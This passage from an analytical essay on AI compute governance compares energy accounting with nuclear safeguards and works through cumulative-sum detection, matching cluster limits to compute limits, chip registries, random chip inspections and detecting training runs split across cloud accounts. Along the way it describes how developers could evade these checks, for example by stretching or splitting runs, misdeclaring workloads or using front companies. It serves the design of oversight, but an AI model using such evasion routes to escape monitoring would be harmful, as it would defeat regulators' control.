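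The IAEA's glossary distinguishes two ways of taking that amount. In an abrupt diversion, the state removes a significant quantity in a single action. In a protracted diversion, it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period. This period is the time between two full inventories, commonly about a year. The 90-day version of the reference run resembles an abrupt diversion, and the stretched version resembles a protracted one.

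The IAEA uses different checks for large losses of nuclear material and small repeated ones. Interim inspections can reveal a large loss before the next stocktaking is due, but they would miss small repeated losses. To find those, inspectors use the stocktaking to compare what entered the plant, what left it and what remains, and look at the material that is unaccounted for. A data centre regime could pair a power limit with a cumulative energy threshold for the same reasons.

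The definition of protracted diversion in nuclear safeguards has the same problem with accounting periods as a limit on electricity use. A state that took 4 kg of plutonium a year would collect a significant quantity in two years, but with annual balances the diversion would fall outside the definition. Statisticians who work on safeguards therefore also study how discrepancies add up from one period to the next.

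Accounting for a data centre's energy differs from accounting for nuclear material in two important ways. First, plutonium removed from a plant leaves a shortfall, which inspectors can look for by comparing the stock with the records. A data centre uses up its electricity whether or not the work was declared, so inspectors can only compare the total with what the declared work should have needed. Second, the IAEA plans its inspections around how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components, which it estimates at 7–10 days for plutonium metal and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. A finished model needs no such conversion and its owner can copy it the same day, so detection has to come while the training run is still going.

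### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories, suits this kind of problem. It keeps a running total of how far the readings have been above normal, rather than checking whether a single day's reading is unusually high.

Suppose a declared data centre averages 100 MW, or 2,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. Each day the operator declares how much work the site did, and a formula converts this into expected energy. The actual energy differs from the expected figure by a random amount with a standard deviation of 240 MWh, or 10%. The inspector updates the total daily:

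**new total = old total + today's excess − allowance (or zero, if that is negative)**

and investigates when the total passes an alarm level.

Suppose the allowance is 120 MWh a day and the alarm level is 1,920 MWh. If the site has no hidden training run, the excess averages zero, so the total falls by 120 MWh on an average day after the allowance is subtracted, and it keeps returning to zero. A hidden 10 MW training run would add 240 MWh a day. The total would then rise by 120 MWh on an average day and pass the alarm level after about 16 days. The run might not make any single day look suspicious, because a fluctuation of 240 MWh is ordinary for this site.

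The next table compares several versions of the test with a simple rule that raises an alarm when one day's energy is 720 MWh above expected. These are invented numbers for one site, and the averages for the cumulative-sum test come from a standard approximation.

| Test | Time between false alarms | Time to detect 10 MW | Time to detect 5 MW | Time to detect 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day 720 MWh above expected | 2 years | 44 days | 161 days | 1.5 years |
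| Allowance 120 MWh, alarm at 1,200 MWh | 2.5 years | 10 days | 38 days | 1.1 years |
| Allowance 120 MWh, alarm at 1,920 MWh | 52 years | 16 days | 84 days | 13 years |
| Allowance 12 MWh, alarm at 10,800 MWh | 52 years | 48 days | 100 days | 2 years |

Raising the alarm level from 1,200 to 1,920 MWh makes false alarms about twenty times rarer and delays detection of a 10 MW run by only six days. In a regime with 1,000 such sites, false alarms would fall from one a day to one every 19 days. A 380-day run does no real damage in those six days, though a fast hidden run might. Stretching therefore helps the inspector in one respect, because the inspector has time to wait for stronger evidence.

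Detecting a 1 MW run requires a smaller allowance and much more time. The last version of the test takes two years on average, by which time a run using today's methods would have used 17 GWh, about a fifth of the energy it needs. But a developer who waited for better methods would train for only 233 days and would probably finish before the alarm. The inspector could lower the alarm level until the test detected a 1 MW run in about 234 days on average, but every honest site would then have a false alarm every two and a half years. Even with the lower alarm level, the developer would in many cases finish the model before the alarm.

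A cheat could also spread the 10 MW across ten such sites, with 1 MW at each. The last version of the test, applied to one site, would still take two years on average to find the run. If the inspector first added up the excesses from all ten sites, their random errors would partly cancel, and a suitable test would find the run in about four months with the same interval between false alarms. Energy accounts can therefore reveal a hidden run sooner when they cover an operator's sites together, but only if someone knows the sites are related.

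These detection times optimistically assume that daily errors are independent. A heatwave raises the cooling load for a week, and a new product can change how users behave for months. If each error lasted a week, detecting the 10 MW run would take about 87 days instead of 16 at the same false-alarm rate. The power-signal tests had the same problem.

A constant error is worse than a random one because it doesn't cancel out over more days. If the formula overestimates the energy needed for honest work by 1%, it hides a 1 MW run at this site indefinitely. An operator has a strong incentive to inflate the estimate, for example by understating its cooling efficiency. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes close equivalents, such as overstating how much material a plant shipped out or hiding a diversion inside the normal measurement discrepancy. Inspectors could measure the energy needed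 for a known task themselves, but they would have to repeat the measurement whenever the owner changed the chips or the software.

The operator could also declare its electricity use accurately but lie about what its chips were doing. If it says that 7,700 of its chips were answering users' questions when they were training a model, the actual energy matches the expected figure and the running total stays near zero. To discover the run, an inspector would need records from the chips or other evidence of what they were computing.

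## Matching a limit on cluster size to a limit on total computation

Records of what the chips computed would let a regulator limit training compute directly. The limit would cover the whole run rather than a fixed accounting period. The reference run takes 10^26 FLOP whether it lasts 90 days or ten years, so stretching it out wouldn't bring it under a limit of 10^25 FLOP. More efficient chips wouldn't weaken this limit as they would an energy limit, which allows more computation as chips use less energy per operation.

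A limit on total computation depends on someone knowing the training run exists, and a government that trains in secret can ignore it as easily as an energy limit.

Several proposals combine a limit on total training compute with a cluster limit, a threshold on the speed or number of chips that work together. Owners must declare any cluster above the threshold, and inspectors then check how it is used. But if the cluster limit is too high relative to the compute limit, a developer can train a forbidden model on an undeclared cluster by running the cluster for long enough.

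### Laws that count only total compute

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set compute thresholds but don't limit cluster size. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the EU law presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Rahman summarises its duties as transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million.

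A developer who obeys these laws gains nothing by stretching a training run. At 10 MW, the reference run would pass the European threshold after 38 days instead of nine, and the same duties would apply.

The developer might gain something by dividing the work into stages, if each stage counted separately. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", which leaves room for argument about what to include. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the released model, with specific exclusions. On that rule, a developer couldn't restart the count by pausing for six months and calling the second half fine-tuning. (They wrote the study as outside experts for the Commission's research service, and it doesn't state the Commission's position.)

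*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for hard caps on computation. Its appendixes include the computation used to prepare data, so if a small model learns from the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. This would stop developers from using distillation to get a capable model under the limit, though a regulator would have to know where the training data came from.

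A limit can also apply to all the computation a developer uses over a period, rather than to each model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers a budget of operations that resets at regular intervals. A slow run could use a little of each period's budget, as it could with an annual energy limit.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to initial training. For a run at 10 MW, that would give a regulator more than a year's warning. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters to find undeclared runs. Regulators would therefore have to decide how large a cluster must be to warrant monitoring, even under a law whose threshold is set only in FLOP.

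### The design rule

Since training compute is speed × utilisation × time, the largest undeclared cluster stays within the compute limit only if

**cluster limit × utilisation × longest plausible run < compute limit**

Rearranging this gives the time that a cluster just below the first limit needs to exceed the second:

**time to exceed the compute limit = compute limit ÷ (cluster limit × utilisation)**

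If that time is shorter than the longest run a developer would plausibly attempt, the two limits don't match.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same reasoning. According to its commentary, limiting the speed of unmonitored hardware would make an illegally large training run on that hardware "infeasibly slow".

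Rahman estimates that a run is worth continuing for up to 4.5 months without a treaty and 740 days under one. The table uses these figures as the longest plausible run lengths, with 40% utilisation and speeds for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Law or proposal | Cluster limit | Compute limit | Time to exceed it | Longer than 4.5 months? | Longer than 740 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 FLOP/s (101,000 H100s) | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | No | No |
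| Aguirre, registration | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | Yes | No |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | Yes | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 7.9 years | Yes | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | Yes | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 years | Yes | Yes |
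| Scher and colleagues, further training of old models | 16 H100s | 10^23 FLOP | 183 days | Yes | No |

The figures for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. The same comparison lists a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for Aguirre, but his appendix applies that figure to how fast a finished model may run. Clusters above his separate threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing.

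Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025, has the largest mismatch between the two limits. Its cluster threshold is about three times the size of the cluster in the 90-day reference run, so a developer could have done that run without stretching it and without having to report the cluster, though it would still have had to report the run itself. The mismatch hardly mattered for the companies the order was written for, because they could be expected to comply, but a treaty that copied its numbers would have a serious gap.

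A law should apply its compute limit to every training run, whatever the size of the cluster. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* interprets one provision of the order as counting the 10^26 FLOP only if the developer used them on a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s in a single data centre. On that reading, a slightly smaller cluster running for 29 days would have escaped the provision.

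Aguirre's registration threshold is adequate only while AI is advancing quickly. Without a treaty, few developers would want to train for 289 days on 1,000 H100s, but under Rahman's treaty assumptions the run would be well worth finishing. No plausible schedule would let developers get around Aguirre's prohibition at 10^27 FLOP by stretching a run.

### How small the cluster limit has to be

The rule also works in reverse, giving the largest cluster that can go undeclared under a chosen compute limit:

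| Compute limit | If runs last up to 4.5 months | If runs last up to 740 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 210 H100s, 0.28 MW | 40 H100s, 0.05 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 2,100 H100s, 2.8 MW | 400 H100s, 0.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | 21,000 H100s, 28 MW | 4,000 H100s, 5 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 210,000 H100s, 280 MW | 40,000 H100s, 51 MW |

A treaty that slows progress makes long runs more worthwhile, so enforcing the same compute limit requires a cluster limit more than five times stricter. The 7,700 H100s at a 10 MW site can do about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 740 days. For any compute limit below that, the matching cluster is too small for satellites to find reliably. This applies to most of the right-hand column.

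These cluster sizes leave no margin. Developers lose little by training somewhat longer than the optimal time, so a cautious designer would allow for three-year training runs under a treaty instead of two-year runs. If developers used 8-bit arithmetic, the permitted cluster size would have to be halved again.

Better chips don't weaken a cluster limit written in FLOP/s, because a newer chip counts as several H100s. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and the regime lowers its limit on total computation to match, the cluster limit has to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would drop to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. At the 50% yearly improvement that Rahman assumes under a treaty, it would still be about seven after two years.

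Limits on compute may not slow the research that causes this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined how much compute past innovations had needed and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research directly.

### Why Scher and colleagues chose 16

Scher and colleagues make the same calculation but assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which both favour the cheat. Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their draft begins to require approval and monitoring. They would take two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider "somewhat impractical". With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, reaching the prohibited level would take two and a half years.

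The number format matters because the draft measures the two limits differently. It rates a chip by its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the operations per second without raising the cluster's rated size. But every 8-bit operation counts in full towards the compute limit. If developers learned to train entirely in 4-bit formats, a cluster rated at 16 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year at 50% utilisation. A designer should therefore apply the rule using the fastest format that works for training.

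Two years is 731 days on their inputs, slightly less than the 740 days for which Rahman estimates a run is worth continuing. A developer who used all 740 would exceed the limit by about 1%. That excess is harmless in itself, but it means 16 is close to the highest number that works.

Scher and colleagues also give reasons for not setting the limit below 16 H100s. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own them, and nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that locating data centres with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They think a limit of 16 is plausibly strict enough when combined with their ban on research, but admit that enforcing it would be challenging and that it may have to come down to eight.

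The draft's cluster limit is least effective at enforcing the limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that in 183 days, or 91 days with 8-bit arithmetic. Many of these models are already public, so a violator could download one and keep training it. To rule this out over 740 days, the cluster limit would have to fall to about two H100s, which would cover ordinary research workstations. Enforcing the post-training limit therefore requires other means, such as informants or the research ban.

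### Enforcing a limit too small to see

Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kW, roughly as much as 20 American homes. Even a site with 100 H100s is hard to distinguish from an ordinary business by its power use, so power monitoring could not identify one a sixth of that size. Enforcing the limit therefore requires chip registries and inspections.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities and register its chips by location, type and, where available, serial number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not write off good chips as scrap. Owners of smaller clusters could keep them undeclared but could not network them together or rotate chips among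 sites to avoid monitoring.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips can work no matter how low the limit is, because inspectors follow each chip from the factory. Few companies make the essential equipment and parts. For example, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.

Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. Epoch AI links 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips. Small companies presumably use most of them for ordinary work, but all of them would be missing from the register at the start.

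Dividing a run among several sites weakens any limit that applies to each site separately. To counter this, Rahman recommends that owners also declare any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster can stay under a speed limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. Rahman estimates that the memory threshold would make a secret divided run of 10^25 FLOP about 50% more expensive, and that whoever ran it would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the draft agreement now includes this threshold.

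The memory threshold also helps against stretching at a single site, because it doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Rahman calculates that 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of about 91 billion parameters during training. By the standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size should get almost exactly 10^24 FLOP of training. A developer could keep training it for another five years, but the extra computation would improve it much less than it would improve a larger model. The memory limit matches a limit on computation only roughly, because developers often train small models for longer than the rule suggests.

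### Checking what registered chips have done

Once a chip is registered, inspectors still have to find out how its owner used it. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would save a copy of part of the model it is training, perhaps once every ten days on average, for later inspection. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in a harmless model just before each copy. The chip stores only a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice no other data would produce, and the owner keeps the copy itself.

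Inspectors check the serial number of each chip in their random sample, look for signs of tampering and read the stored codes. For each code, the owner must produce the matching copy and a record of the training run behind it, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then test whether the recorded run could have produced that copy. Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so Shavit looks for ways to detect false records with far less, and treats this as an unsolved problem.

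A stretched run might seem to have an advantage here, because it uses fewer chips and a random inspection is less likely to hit one of them. But it also goes through more rounds of inspection. For each round,

**chance that one inspected chip reveals the run = share of the owner's chips in the run × chance that the chip saved a copy since the last round**

Halving the number of chips halves this chance, and doubling the length of the run doubles the number of inspections. Suppose the owner has a million registered chips, and inspectors examine 20 of them every 30 days:

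| Reference run | Chance per inspected chip | Chips inspected during the run | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,500 chips for 90 days | 3.1% | 60 | 85% |
| 7,700 chips for 380 days | 0.73% | 253 | 84% |
| 770 chips for 10.4 years | 0.07% | 2,530 | 84% |

Shavit calculates that stretching a run improves the chance of evading inspection by less than 5%. The chance that random sampling detects a run depends on its chip-hours, which stretching leaves unchanged. Stretching also gives inspectors more time to stop the run. If they catch it at its halfway point, they have 190 days left to stop the slower version, compared with 45 for the faster one.

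The table treats every copy from the run as evidence. Under a rule that only bans training above a certain total, copies from before the run passed that total don't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped in time. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, and suggests setting the inspection target well below the real limit to catch runs earlier. Scher and colleagues propose requiring approval from 10^22 FLOP, which largely avoids the problem because nearly all of an unapproved 10^26 FLOP run would be incriminating.

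The number of inspections rises as the compute limit falls. Shavit estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many inspectors, which would be a large but still plausible staff.

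The scheme has two bigger weaknesses. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs, and owners may not be able to add them. Accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for a chip to distinguish such work from training. Until someone finds one, a regime would have to exempt some chips, and anyone trying to cheat would want to use those.

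### Runs split into segments

A developer who rents chips can also split a run into successive segments that each stay below the reporting threshold. It trains for a few weeks in one cloud account, saves the partly trained model, and continues in another account or with another company. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank transfer into small payments to avoid money-laundering checks.

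Their method uses records that cloud companies mostly keep already. The company compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, speed, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. For a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a single-job threshold of 10^24, so that segments of a larger run are also counted. The company then adds up a customer's possible training jobs over every interval of time, and flags the customer for inspection if either the total operations or the average speed is too high.

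Seferis and Fist choose the speed threshold using a rule very close to the design rule. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and set the threshold low enough that training a frontier model at that speed would take three to four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 2,000 to 2,700 H100s. The 10 MW version of the reference run uses 7,700 H100s, so the speed check would flag it almost immediately. The 1 MW version would pass the speed check, and the limit on total computation would flag it only as it finished, after ten years.

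Seferis and Fist regard a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe", because the state of the art will have advanced by then. That is too optimistic if the developer can wait for better training methods before starting. With methods improving threefold each year, a developer just under the speed threshold could match the same model in 2.0 to 2.3 years. The later run would need less than a third of the 10^26 FLOP, so it would also stay under the limit on total computation. Seferis and Fist do cite the threefold figure and say experts should revise the thresholds regularly.

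As Seferis and Fist describe it, the method examines jobs that are running or that a customer has booked. To add up a slow sequence of segments, companies would also have to keep finished jobs in the calculation for years and share them with a central body, since the next segment may run elsewhere. They would also have to recognise when different accounts belong to the same customer. The method relies on identity checks for this, which a government with several front companies could probably defeat.

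The paper acknowledges only one failure. The method finds parallel parts of a training run by the data traffic between them, so it fails when separate jobs exchange almost no data. The paper relies on assumptions about cloud companies and doesn't test the method on real records. The method also covers only rented chips. If a state owns its data centre, there is no cloud company to report it, and whether anyone adds up the segments of its training runs depends on the register and the inspectors.
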